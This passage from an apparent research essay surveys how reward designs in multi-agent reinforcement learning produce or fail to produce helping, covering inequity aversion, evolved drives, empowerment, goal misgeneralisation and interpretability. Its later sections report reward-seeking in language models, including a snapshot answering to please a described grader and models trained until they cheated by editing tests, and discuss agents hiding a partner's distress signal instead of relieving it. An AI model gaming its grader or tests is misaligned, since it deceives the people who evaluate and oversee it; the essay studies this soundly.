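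Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the overlap wouldn't last. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but she learns the difference in one bite. A baby who enjoys seeing someone else hugged will soon learn that she doesn't feel other people's hugs. A commenter objected that helping others usually benefits the helper, especially a young animal that can't look after itself, and that this could be enough to sustain the habit. Byrnes answered that people readily drop habits when their circumstances change. For example, he wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough.

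The observation-only agents could see the Partner's need and ignored it, as Byrnes would expect. But they are a poor test of Millidge's idea, because their networks received the two energy levels as separate inputs, and nothing made them likely to represent the Partner's hunger and their own in a similar way. A better test would send both agents' expressions through one shared network and check whether selfish Possessors help at first and then stop.

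Coupling avoids the unlearning that Byrnes describes because the estimate of the Partner's hunger is part of the reward. In Byrnes's example, if the innate reward system punished you only while a spider was in view, you would soon learn to feel better by closing your eyes, even with the spider still beside you. For the fear to last, the belief that a spider is nearby has to trigger a real punishment. Similarly, the self-decoder lowers the Possessor's reward when the Partner looks hungry, for as long as it reads the Partner's expression correctly.

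That arrangement would also give the Possessor a reason to look away, if it could. Suppose the Partner's energy is at −0.6 and the designers let the Possessor hide the Partner's face, with a hidden face counted as no hunger. Feeding the Partner would earn the Possessor about +5.4 through the coupling term. Hiding the face would earn it +18, which it would keep only if it never looked again. Adding this action to the five-cell world would be an easy way to test whether coupled agents relieve their Partner's hunger or only their own share of it.

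## Cooperation from rewards that do not simply add another's payoff

Yoshida and Man's agents shared food because their reward counted a partner's hunger as their own. Other researchers have tried drives based on comparing everyone's earnings, or drives that depend only on where another agent can go or what it does next. In a few simulations, the agents have no reward at all. We learn more from an agent's helping when the designer wrote less of another's welfare into its reward.

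It also matters whether the agents do better than they would with a team reward, and whether they keep cooperating when the game or the strength of the drive changes. If researchers kept a drive only because it produced cooperation, the cooperation is less surprising.

### Guilt and envy

Many people dislike having less than others, and some also dislike having more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents both dislikes, using a formula from behavioural economics:

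$$u_i = r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

Here *rᵢ* is the agent's own payoff and *N* is the number of agents. The weight α sets how much the agent loses when it earns less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and β sets how much it loses when it earns more, which they call guilt.

With two players, this is closer to a team reward than it looks. An agent that is ahead receives

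$$(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{own}}+\beta\,r_{\text{other}}$$

which is a team reward with *w* equal to β/(1 − β). An agent that is behind gives the other's payoff a negative weight, so it gains when the other loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, the row player's reward becomes:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3 | −4α |
| **Row player defects** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

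If the column player cooperates, the row player does better by cooperating once β is above a quarter. This is the same threshold as before, since a β of a quarter corresponds to a *w* of a third. But if the column player defects, the row player does better by defecting too, whatever the weights. Two inequity-averse players can therefore get stuck in mutual defection, whereas a large enough team reward would get them out of it.

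Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, an earlier version of Commons Harvest. In both games, an agent can fire a beam at another agent. It loses 1 point for firing, and any agent it hits loses 50. Since agents eat apples at different times, they compare running totals of their rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less.

Guilt produced cooperation in Clean Up, where two agents in each group of five did most of the cleaning. Envy made no difference there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent got the group to harvest sustainably by fining the others for taking too many apples. The fines also wiped out much of what the group earned. Which half of the drive helped therefore depended on the game. Hughes and colleagues chose the weights, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, by trying a range of values.

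They also built two-room games in which one player could press a button to change the other's supply of apples. Guilty agents gave away their own apples more often than selfish agents did, although this could only leave them with fewer. When a poorer player could destroy a richer player's apples, envious agents did so even though they gained nothing.

Hughes and colleagues chose not to compare their agents with a team reward because, they argued, it assumes away the question of how individuals become altruistic. But their own agents read everyone's rewards at every step, so the comparison is fair, and Mohamed and colleagues have since made it. In their five-agent version of Clean Up, agents that received their own reward plus a weighted average of the others' collected 1,530 apples. The poorest agent in these groups earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The best inequity-averse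 groups collected about 12% fewer apples, but every agent ate about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

That result depended on a particular design. Each agent made its own estimate of the others' rewards and added a forecast of what they would earn later, so an agent busy cleaning the river no longer looked worse off. When agents compared true rewards without the forecast, strong guilt stopped them from eating any apples at all, probably because the guilt outweighed the reward. If the running total of rewards fades by 2.5% a step, one apple adds about 40 to it, summed over all steps. At a β of 0.05, an agent that is ahead of everyone and stays ahead would lose about 2 points to guilt for an apple worth 1.

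In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards ended with a group score of −1,935 because they fired at each other or almost stopped harvesting. When agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, the forecast destroyed cooperation in the groups it had previously helped to cooperate.

Further problems arise when agents receive different rewards for the same action. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, put ten agents in Harvest and gave five of them a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. The low-reward agents were always behind, and with inequity aversion they stopped moving. With a related drive that aims at a fixed ratio between an agent's own rewards and others', the low-reward agents used a beam to temporarily remove the high-reward agents from the game, because this narrowed the gap.

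Demir and colleagues' main repair is to measure each agent's running total against its own best and worst so far:

$$\hat e_i=\frac{e_i-e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}}$$

Together with two smaller changes, this got both kinds of agent to cooperate. The extra line is short, but with it the drive no longer reacts to an agent having a third as much as its neighbour, provided the agent is doing well by its own standards.

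### Letting a search choose the drive

Hughes and colleagues wrote their drive by hand and tuned two numbers. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used simulated evolution to find the whole function. Each agent's extra reward came from a tiny neural network:

$$u=\mathbf v^{\top}\sigma\!\left(\mathbf W^{\top}\mathbf f+\mathbf b\right)$$

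The input **f** lists the recent rewards of all five players, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. With two hidden units, the drive has only 14 adjustable numbers, so it is compact.

Each agent learned to play by ordinary reinforcement learning while its drive stayed fixed. On a slower timescale, the program copied successful drives and changed them slightly at random. The outcome depended on how the program defined success and which agents played together.

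| How the drives evolved | Result |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own drive, judged by its own score, with random partners | No better than having no extra drive in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| The same, but cooperative agents play with other cooperative agents | High scores in both games |
| All five players share a drive, judged by the group's total score, with random partners | High scores in both games, similar to inequity aversion |

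Without an extra drive, groups scored about 0 in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest. Matching cooperators with each other did not help agents that had no extra drive, so agents needed both the drive and the matching.

Wang and colleagues then examined the best-performing shared drives. In Clean Up, one of the two hidden units had almost no effect, and they interpreted the other as making it rewarding for an agent when others are rewarded. The search had more or less reproduced the team reward. In Harvest, it produced two large weights of opposite sign, so this drive did not carry over from one game to the other either.

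The shared drives were bound to be cooperative in some sense, because the program kept only those whose groups collected many apples. Wang and colleagues had moved the group's payoff from the reward function to the rule for choosing reward functions. Such a search will probably succeed if any available function produces cooperation, and a function close to a team reward was available from the start. The search's success is therefore weak evidence about where human values come from.

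Choosing a drive by its results also exaggerates how well it works. Suppose a team tests 50 candidate rewards, each of which would average 100 apples in the long run, and test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 30. The best of the 50 will score about 167. Mohamed and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their settings on a few training runs, freezing them, and then training eight new groups from scratch.

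Testing the winning reward again only rules out that it won by luck. Suppose one of the 50 rewards does make agents share and the other 49 do not. The winner will pass every further test, and it is a valid example of a short reward that produces prosocial behaviour. But the 49 failures make it seem less likely that evolution came upon such a drive without selecting for cooperation. Natural selection had no rule that kept whatever was best for the group. The version of Wang and colleagues' experiment that selected agents by their own scores is closer to natural selection, and with random partners it produced no cooperation in Clean Up.

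### Opening doors

A designer who wants an agent to help may not know what the other agent wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for the number of options open to another agent, the leader. They reasoned that agents with very different goals all tend to benefit from having more options. The simplest version of the reward counts the states that the leader can reach within *n* steps. A more refined version uses the entropy of the leader's state *n* steps ahead, which is large when the leader could end up in many places with similar probability:

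$$H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)=-\sum_{s}P(S_{t+n}=s\mid s_t)\,\log P(S_{t+n}=s\mid s_t)$$

This is close to Cannell's empowerment, except that the helper maximises somebody else's.

In the five-cell row, a leader in the middle can reach all five cells within two moves. If a closed door blocks the way to its right, it can reach only three, so a helper with this reward will open the door. But the same reward can also make the helper obstruct the leader. If the leader wants food at the right-hand end, where it could reach only three cells within two moves, the helper does better by keeping it in the middle. If the helper instead counts the cells within four moves, the leader can reach the whole row from anywhere, and the helper has no reason to interfere.

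Franzmeyer and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour. In one gridworld, the leader had to go through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way, but some short-sighted ones blocked the entrance. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an earlier method that rewards a helper for a person's empowerment. Helpers trained this way opened the door only when they looked three steps ahead, and at that setting they also blocked the dead end.

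A third helper received a reward whenever the leader got the apple, and it always succeeded. This is the right comparison because the reward is a team reward without the helper's own payoff. In a harder foraging game, where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, helpers rewarded for the leader's options did about as well as helpers rewarded for its success. In a game of tag, helpers rewarded for the leader's options protected it from pursuers better. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the leader's options change at every step, whereas the alternative reward arrived only when somebody caught the leader. The advantage therefore probably came from easier credit assignment.

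For the foraging and tag games, they measured the leader's options by the entropy of its next action, calculated directly from its policy. A helper outside a simulation would have to estimate that entropy from the leader's behaviour. It might also raise its reward by keeping the leader undecided, since an undecided agent's next action has high entropy.

Giving one agent more options can leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that learns to help the user. The assistant's reward does not include the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers measure only after training. An assistant that stops in a corridor to let its user pass therefore has no incentive to consider a bystander waiting at the other end. Adding every bystander's options to the reward might fix this, but the designer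 would then have to decide who counts and how much.

### Influence over others' actions

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the other agents' welfare out of the extra reward entirely. Each agent still earned points for apples, but it also earned a reward for changing what others did:

$$c^k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\right]$$

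The first probability describes what agent *j* is likely to do given what agent *k* actually did, and the second averages over everything *k* might have done. *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Suppose your neighbour is equally likely to turn left or right, averaged over all your possible actions. You point to some apples on the left, and the chance that she turns left rises to 0.9. Your reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If you had instead scared her so that she turned right with probability 0.9, you would have earned the same reward, because the formula does not include whether she is better off.

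Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the influence reward with groups of five agents. In the basic version, some agents acted before the others and earned the reward by influencing what they did. In another, agents earned it by influencing others through messages. In the last, each agent learned to predict what the others would do and used its predictions to work out how much influence it had. The table gives the groups' total scores.

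| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, own predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the selfish agents in both games, but the best version for Clean Up was the worst of the three for Harvest. Jaques and colleagues searched over many settings and reported the best. The weight on influence ranged from 0.146 to 4.825 across the six combinations of version and game, although the measure of influence also varied.

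In one of the basic Clean Up groups, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so others that couldn't see the apples could learn from its movements whether there were any. Influence through messages should also be helpful, because the listeners' actions earned them only apples, and they had no reason to act on a message unless it helped them find some. The agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that this benefit may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, because listeners would stop acting on a liar's messages.

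They also tested the drive in a world where one agent was trapped in a box and another could either let it out or eat from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. But the designers had made the kindest action also the most influential. A useful control would start with both agents free and give one of them a button that shuts the other in. If the influence reward led agents to press that button too, we could learn little about helping from the rescues.

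The table of scores does not include a team reward. In a supplementary experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus 0.85 times the sum of the others', the best weight they found. This raised the group's total in both games, but in every Clean Up group that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent earned nothing. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Clean Up, agents with a form of team reward collected 1,530 apples, against 392 for the best influence agents in Jaques and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different learning algorithms and gave agents different views of the map. Still, these results don't suggest that rewarding influence works better than a team reward.

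### Feeding without a reward

In some simulations, no one gives the agents a reward or scores their behaviour. They eat, breed and die, and their offspring inherit slightly altered copies of their neural networks. If helping appears, it isn't because the researchers rewarded it.

It does appear in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024). They put 2,000 agents with random networks into a 100-by-100 gridworld where plants grow. A newborn has 65 units of energy and loses 1.1 per step while active, so without food it lasts about 59 steps, short of the 100 it needs to become an adult. A plant provides 20 units, and any agent can use a "feed" action to give that much of its own energy to an agent in front of it.

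Biologists have a formula for when such a sacrifice should spread, known as Hamilton's rule:

$$r\,b>c$$

Here *c* is the number of future offspring the giver loses by the act, *b* is the number the receiver gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Each agent has a single parent and inherits nearly all of its network, so *r* is close to 1. Suppose a parent that gives up a meal to its child has 0.1 fewer future offspring, and the child has 0.2 more. Parents that feed their young will then leave more descendants, and the habit will spread even though it doesn't benefit the parent.

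Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants in several ways, such as reducing the energy they got from each plant. As they predicted, parents then fed others more often and favoured their own offspring more strongly. The estimated benefit of being fed explained about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding. The benefit estimate is rough because it compares the lifespans of fed and unfed infants, and infants that live longer have more chances to be fed.

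Their other tests are more convincing. When they stopped agents from recognising their own offspring, the link between benefit and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when they placed newborns at random instead of next to their parents. Keeping the same neighbours also mattered for Alexander and Skyrms's bargainers. The lack of lasting neighbours may help explain why Wang and colleagues' individually evolved drives failed with random partners.

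Taylor-Davies and colleagues changed the conditions and checked a prediction from biology, so their result is better evidence than a single success picked from many attempts. But they supplied the feed action and signals marking, for each agent, which others were infants and which were its own young. A real parent has to learn or inherit a way to recognize both, which is part of the grounding problem.

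Evolution on a much larger scale has not produced any reported helping. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes worlds with up to a million cells and more than 60,000 agents. The project's leader, Aaron Walsman, explains that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation" (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*). Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland from the water to gather food, and agents that could see killed another agent in about three-quarters of their attacks.

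These agents could attack each other but had no action for giving each other anything. Each newborn automatically received a fixed amount of its parent's resources, so parents couldn't choose how much to give. The lack of helping therefore isn't evidence that helping wouldn't evolve if agents were able to help. Bejjani and colleagues found that useful behaviour emerged more reliably in larger worlds, so it would be interesting to add a feed action to one of their larger worlds.

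In both projects, an agent's network stays the same throughout its life. Evolution produced the behaviour directly, with no drive or learning in between. Parental feeding is therefore evidence about how a tendency to help relatives could arise, which bears on the origin claim and not on the behaviour claim.

### The best case for the behaviour claim

Of these drives, the reward for another's options bears most on the behaviour claim. A team reward needs the simulator to supply a measure of each agent's welfare, but Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers did not need one. Their reward had no term for apples or being caught, yet in the harder games they did as well as, or better than, helpers rewarded for the leader's success. The idea came from a general argument about what agents need, and it worked in several quite different games. The influence reward uses even less information about others,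 but it lacks a good comparison with a team reward, and its best form changed from game to game.

The designers still had to specify which agent was the leader and how far ahead the helper should look. More importantly, the helper had almost no competing goals. Apart from a small penalty for leaving the map in the game of tag, its entire reward came from the leader's options. If a helper in the five-cell world also had to eat, researchers could measure how much food it would give up to hold a door open.

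## Why narrow environments leave the learned value undetermined

An agent that gives up food for its partner may still not want its partner to be well. Imagine a version of the five-cell world in which the Possessor regularly carries its spare food to a hungry Partner at the left-hand end. The Partner's hunger shows on its face, the Partner sometimes finds food and returns the favour, and the episode ends if the Partner starves. Any of these would explain what the Possessor does:

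- It wants the Partner to be well.
- It wants the hungry face to disappear.
- It wants the episode to continue.
- It expects the Partner to feed it later.
- It has a habit of taking spare food to the left-hand end and passing it there.

During training, all five lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. Because all five make the observed actions equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves their relative plausibility unchanged, however many training episodes we watch.

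To tell the candidates apart, researchers have to change the world after training. Four changes are enough, because each makes one of the last four candidates behave differently from all the others.

| Change to the world | Wants Partner well | Wants face gone | Wants episode to continue | Expects repayment | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearby button hides the Partner's face | Feeds | Presses button | Feeds | Feeds | Feeds |
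| Starvation no longer ends the episode | Feeds | Feeds | Stops feeding | Feeds | Feeds |
| The Partner can never carry food again | Feeds | Feeds | Feeds | Stops feeding | Feeds |
| The Partner moves to another cell | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it | Goes to the old cell |

Any two candidates differ in at least one row. For example, the button separates an agent that wants its Partner to be well from one that wants the face gone, and the disabled Partner separates an agent that expects repayment from one that acts out of habit.

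The agent must be able to detect each change. If starvation stops ending the episode and nothing signals this, an agent that has finished learning will keep feeding its Partner regardless of which value it has learned. The researchers could turn on a green light whenever starvation is harmless, but the agent must already be able to interpret the light and apply it to the Partner as well as to itself.

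An agent may also have more than one motive. If it wants both longer episodes and future meals, it will keep feeding the Partner if researchers remove one of these reasons, and stop only if they remove both. In the most demanding test, researchers make all four changes at once. An agent that ignored the button and took food to a disabled Partner in a new cell would pass, but it might still care only about how full the Partner's stomach is, and not about its pain.

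Yoshida and Man reported none of these tests and evaluated their trained agents only in the worlds where they had trained them. Their design rules out repayment in two of the three worlds, where the Partner can't act, and a fed Possessor in the food-sharing world earned nothing by prolonging the episode. Moving the Partner in the five-cell world would not have shown what the Possessor valued, because the Possessor's inputs cover its own position, whether it is holding food, and one or both energy levels, but not where the Partner is. A Possessor that valued the Partner's welfare would still have walked to the cell the Partner had left.

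The main version of the experiment has a more basic problem. The Possessor observes at most one number about its Partner, the Partner's energy level. It therefore cannot distinguish wanting the Partner to be well from wanting that number to be near zero, and no change to the world could separate the two.

After training, Leibo and colleagues placed Melting Pot agents among unfamiliar bots. Some of the bots didn't cooperate, so this mainly bears on whether an agent's cooperation depends on others cooperating in return.

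### The coin that never moved

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in the video game CoinRun, which is the same test as moving the Partner to a new cell. They found *goal misgeneralisation*, their term for when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

The agent that ran past the coin had trained on varied levels. A program generated them with different obstacles, and the agent needed this variety to learn to run and jump reliably. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the variety that mattered was in the coin's position relative to the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at getting it, and more random placements helped further.

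Even the agents that had never seen the coin move missed it slightly less often than they would have if it were invisible. They may have learned a weak attraction to the coin alongside a strong tendency to run right.

A smaller amount of variety may not be enough when the wrong goal still works most of the time. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and enlarged the region in steps. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

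In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the delay reduced its reward.

This last result is encouraging for the compact value generator hypothesis. The agent kept pursuing keys after they stopped being useful, and an agent that began feeding a partner in order to be repaid might similarly keep feeding it after it could no longer repay. Human care may have grown out of self-interest this way. But the key-collecting agent was no longer learning, and training on a few more levels with spare keys might have stopped it from collecting keys it didn't need. The same process also gives agents attachments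 nobody would want them to have.

### What decides between two goals

When two features of a goal always appear together in training, the agent's later preference between them depends partly on which one its network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

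Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze. Some agents trained on one object throughout, and others on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. The rewards in both studies treated colour and shape alike, so the difference between their results must come from something else, such as the networks or the way the objects looked.

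The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. An agent can therefore have orderly preferences among things it never had to compare in training.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. In its simplest case, the value an agent gives to a new object, compared with the value it gives to the object it trained on, is

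$$\frac{V(\phi')}{V(\phi)}=\frac{\phi'\cdot M\phi}{\phi\cdot M\phi}$$

where φ lists the features of the training object, φ′ lists those of the new one, and *M* records how strongly the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. Suppose an agent trains on a red cross, learns shape three times as strongly as colour, and doesn't confuse features. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it gets 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the red cross's value. A red ring gets 25%.

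A hungry Partner and a hungry face occur together, as "red" and "cross" do. If a food-sharing agent learns like Brown and Young's, its motivation will divide between the two according to how easily its network picks up each. The agent can see the face but has to infer the Partner's welfare, so there is some reason to expect the face to get the larger share, though nobody has measured this.

The model predicted the agents' preferences well, using 57 adjustable parameters shared across 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training could also predict the preferences of agents with two. Agents often kept values from the first stage through the second, even when the second goal had none of the features they had come to value. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features. Reversing the order of the stages could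 change the final values considerably, although a version of the model that ignored order was almost as accurate overall.

A short list of drives determines values less fully than it seems to. Agents with the same kind of reward ended up with different values because of what they encountered first and which features their networks detected most easily. Brown and Young used only one type of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with a single training run for each agent, so the details may not carry over to other learners. But anyone trying to reproduce a set of values would need to know about the learner and its early experience as well as its reward.

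### Looking inside the network

Researchers might avoid some of these tests if they could read an agent's goal from its network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the cheese-seeking agents from Langosco and colleagues' work. During training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

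Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked the position of the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like a map of the maze. The researchers could often draw the mouse towards a different place by changing these numbers, though their control was only partial. This shows that the mouse used the information to choose its route, not just that the network contained it.

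Researchers could use the same method on a food-sharing agent that sees its Partner's face. They could look for the network's internal estimate of the Partner's hunger and raise it while the face stayed calm. If the agent then brought food, it would be acting on the estimate and not simply on the face. Researchers still wouldn't know why hunger mattered to the agent, because one that expected repayment or wanted the episode to continue would also need to know when its Partner was about to starve.

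Different parts of a network can also point to different goals. In the CoinRun network, one part chose actions and another, the critic, predicted future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the first part had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with a particular location. A researcher who looked for the agent's values only in the critic, which seems the natural place, would have misjudged what the agent would do.

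### More varied training

One remedy, suggested by the 2% of levels with random coins, is to keep varying the world until only the intended value earns full reward. This should work well against habits. For example, a Possessor can't succeed by always going to the left-hand end if its Partner appears in a different cell every time.

Varying the training levels works less well when the reward doesn't distinguish between the rival values. Random coin placement helped because the simulator tracked the coin's position and gave a reward only there. To teach a Possessor to respond to a Partner's hunger rather than its hungry face, researchers would have to include Partners that are hungry but look calm, and reward the Possessor for feeding them. A drive based on facial expressions, like the one Yoshida and Man built with the self-decoder, instead rewards the Possessor when the Partner stops looking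 hungry, so each additional level with a face-hiding button would further train the Possessor to press it.

Training in more varied environments brings an agent's values closer to whatever the reward measures. If the drive depends on outward signs of need, as a brain's must, the variety that would reveal whether an agent cares about the signs rather than the need itself could also train it to care about the signs.

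A sufficiently capable learner can also form an idea of the process that rewards it and try to satisfy that process directly. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and argue that a wider range of training environments may not remove it. A model that correctly guesses how it will be graded earns full reward in every environment, so training doesn't penalise reward-seeking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) of their work, gives a simple example. The researchers asked a late snapshot of o3, from the training run without safety training, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

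Their promise-breaking experiment compared only two snapshots, but they also tested four snapshots on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They taught one copy of each snapshot that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double, and taught another copy the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

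$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{single}\mid\text{grader prefers single})-\text{rate}(\text{single}\mid\text{grader prefers double})$$

If the first copy uses single quotation marks 70% of the time and the second does so 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Setting the two parties' preferences against each other matters because a helpful model told only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users share it.

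Across 14 kinds of coding test, the average gap in the grader's favour increased over the training run, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed much less in tests that set these other parties against one another, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to anything they read about people's preferences. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others, and all four snapshots came from a single run.

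The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests that checked their work. The average gap was 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

Other models may not develop the tendency. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Training a capable model on rewards can thus produce reward-seeking, but it is still unclear under what conditions.

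Variety may be one of those conditions. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it was very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis about variety on real models.

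A rough calculation shows how variety could have this effect. If an agent's 10,000 successful episodes all take place in one environment, training can strengthen a habit suited to that environment 10,000 times. If they are spread equally over 100 environments, each with its own useful habit, training can strengthen each habit only 100 times, but it can still strengthen a strategy that works in all of them 10,000 times.

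More varied environments could also favour care. "Find out what the other agent needs and provide it" is a general strategy that works in every environment where the reward follows the other agent's real welfare. This is the best argument for expecting richer worlds to produce care, and it explains why five cells are too few. But "do whatever the reward process favours" works in all the same environments, and also in those where the reward doesn't follow the other agent's welfare. More variety would therefore make care more likely relative to narrow habits, but not relative to reward-seeking.

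The small agents in gridworlds probably can't seek reward in this sense, because nothing in their worlds would lead them to form an idea of a grader. That makes them easier to study, but it also makes their success less reassuring. Caring for another agent requires understanding its needs in unfamiliar situations, and a learner that can do that may also be able to understand where its own rewards come from.

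People can understand this too, and many still care about their friends. The order in which they learn things may be part of the reason. Someone who already loves a friend has a reason not to look for ways to stop noticing the friend's distress. An artificial agent might likewise do better if it trained first with partners whose faces it couldn't hide, and met the button only later. Brown and Young's finding that early values can survive later training gives this idea some support. But agents in their second stage lost nothing by keeping their old values, whereas a Possessor whose drive depends on faces would get more reward by giving up its early values.

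## What fine-tuned language models add

Researchers can train a language model on a game and then test it in situations that an agent trained in a five-cell world could not interpret. But it is hard to tell how much of the model's behaviour comes from the game.

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it for 1,000 episodes on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main experiment, each episode had five rounds against a tit-for-tat opponent, which copied the model's last move. The prompt contained the payoffs, both players' last moves, and the question of which action would earn the highest possible score. The researchers left out the game's name and called the moves "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect) so that the model couldn't simply reproduce what people have written about the game.

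They compared four main rewards. Two are named after moral theories: deontology, which judges actions by rules, and utilitarianism, which judges them by the total good they produce.

| Reward | What the model earned each round | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect against a cooperator |
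| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Game plus deontological | Its own points, with the same penalty of 3 | To defect about half the time, but not against a cooperator |

The "utilitarian" reward is just the team reward, which makes cooperation the better move in this game. The deontological reward leaves out the players' payoffs but includes the norm itself, so a model that learns to follow the norm is doing what the designers directly rewarded.

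The selfish model didn't learn to serve its own interests very well, since steady cooperation would have earned it more against tit-for-tat. It probably learned to defect because training credited each move only with the points from that round.

### Cooperating when it helps nobody

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the moves "action3" (cooperate) and "action4" (defect). The last two columns below give the average points the two players earn together when the model cooperates or defects against such an opponent.

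| Game | Both cooperate | Model cooperates, opponent defects | Both defect | Joint points if model cooperates | Joint points if model defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 1 | 4 |

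The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in every game. In the first four games, cooperating is at least as good for the two players together as defecting. In Defective Coordination, both players do best by defecting, so a model that had learned to maximize their joint score would have defected. Cooperation had always gone with a high joint score in training, and this model had learned to cooperate, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to run right.

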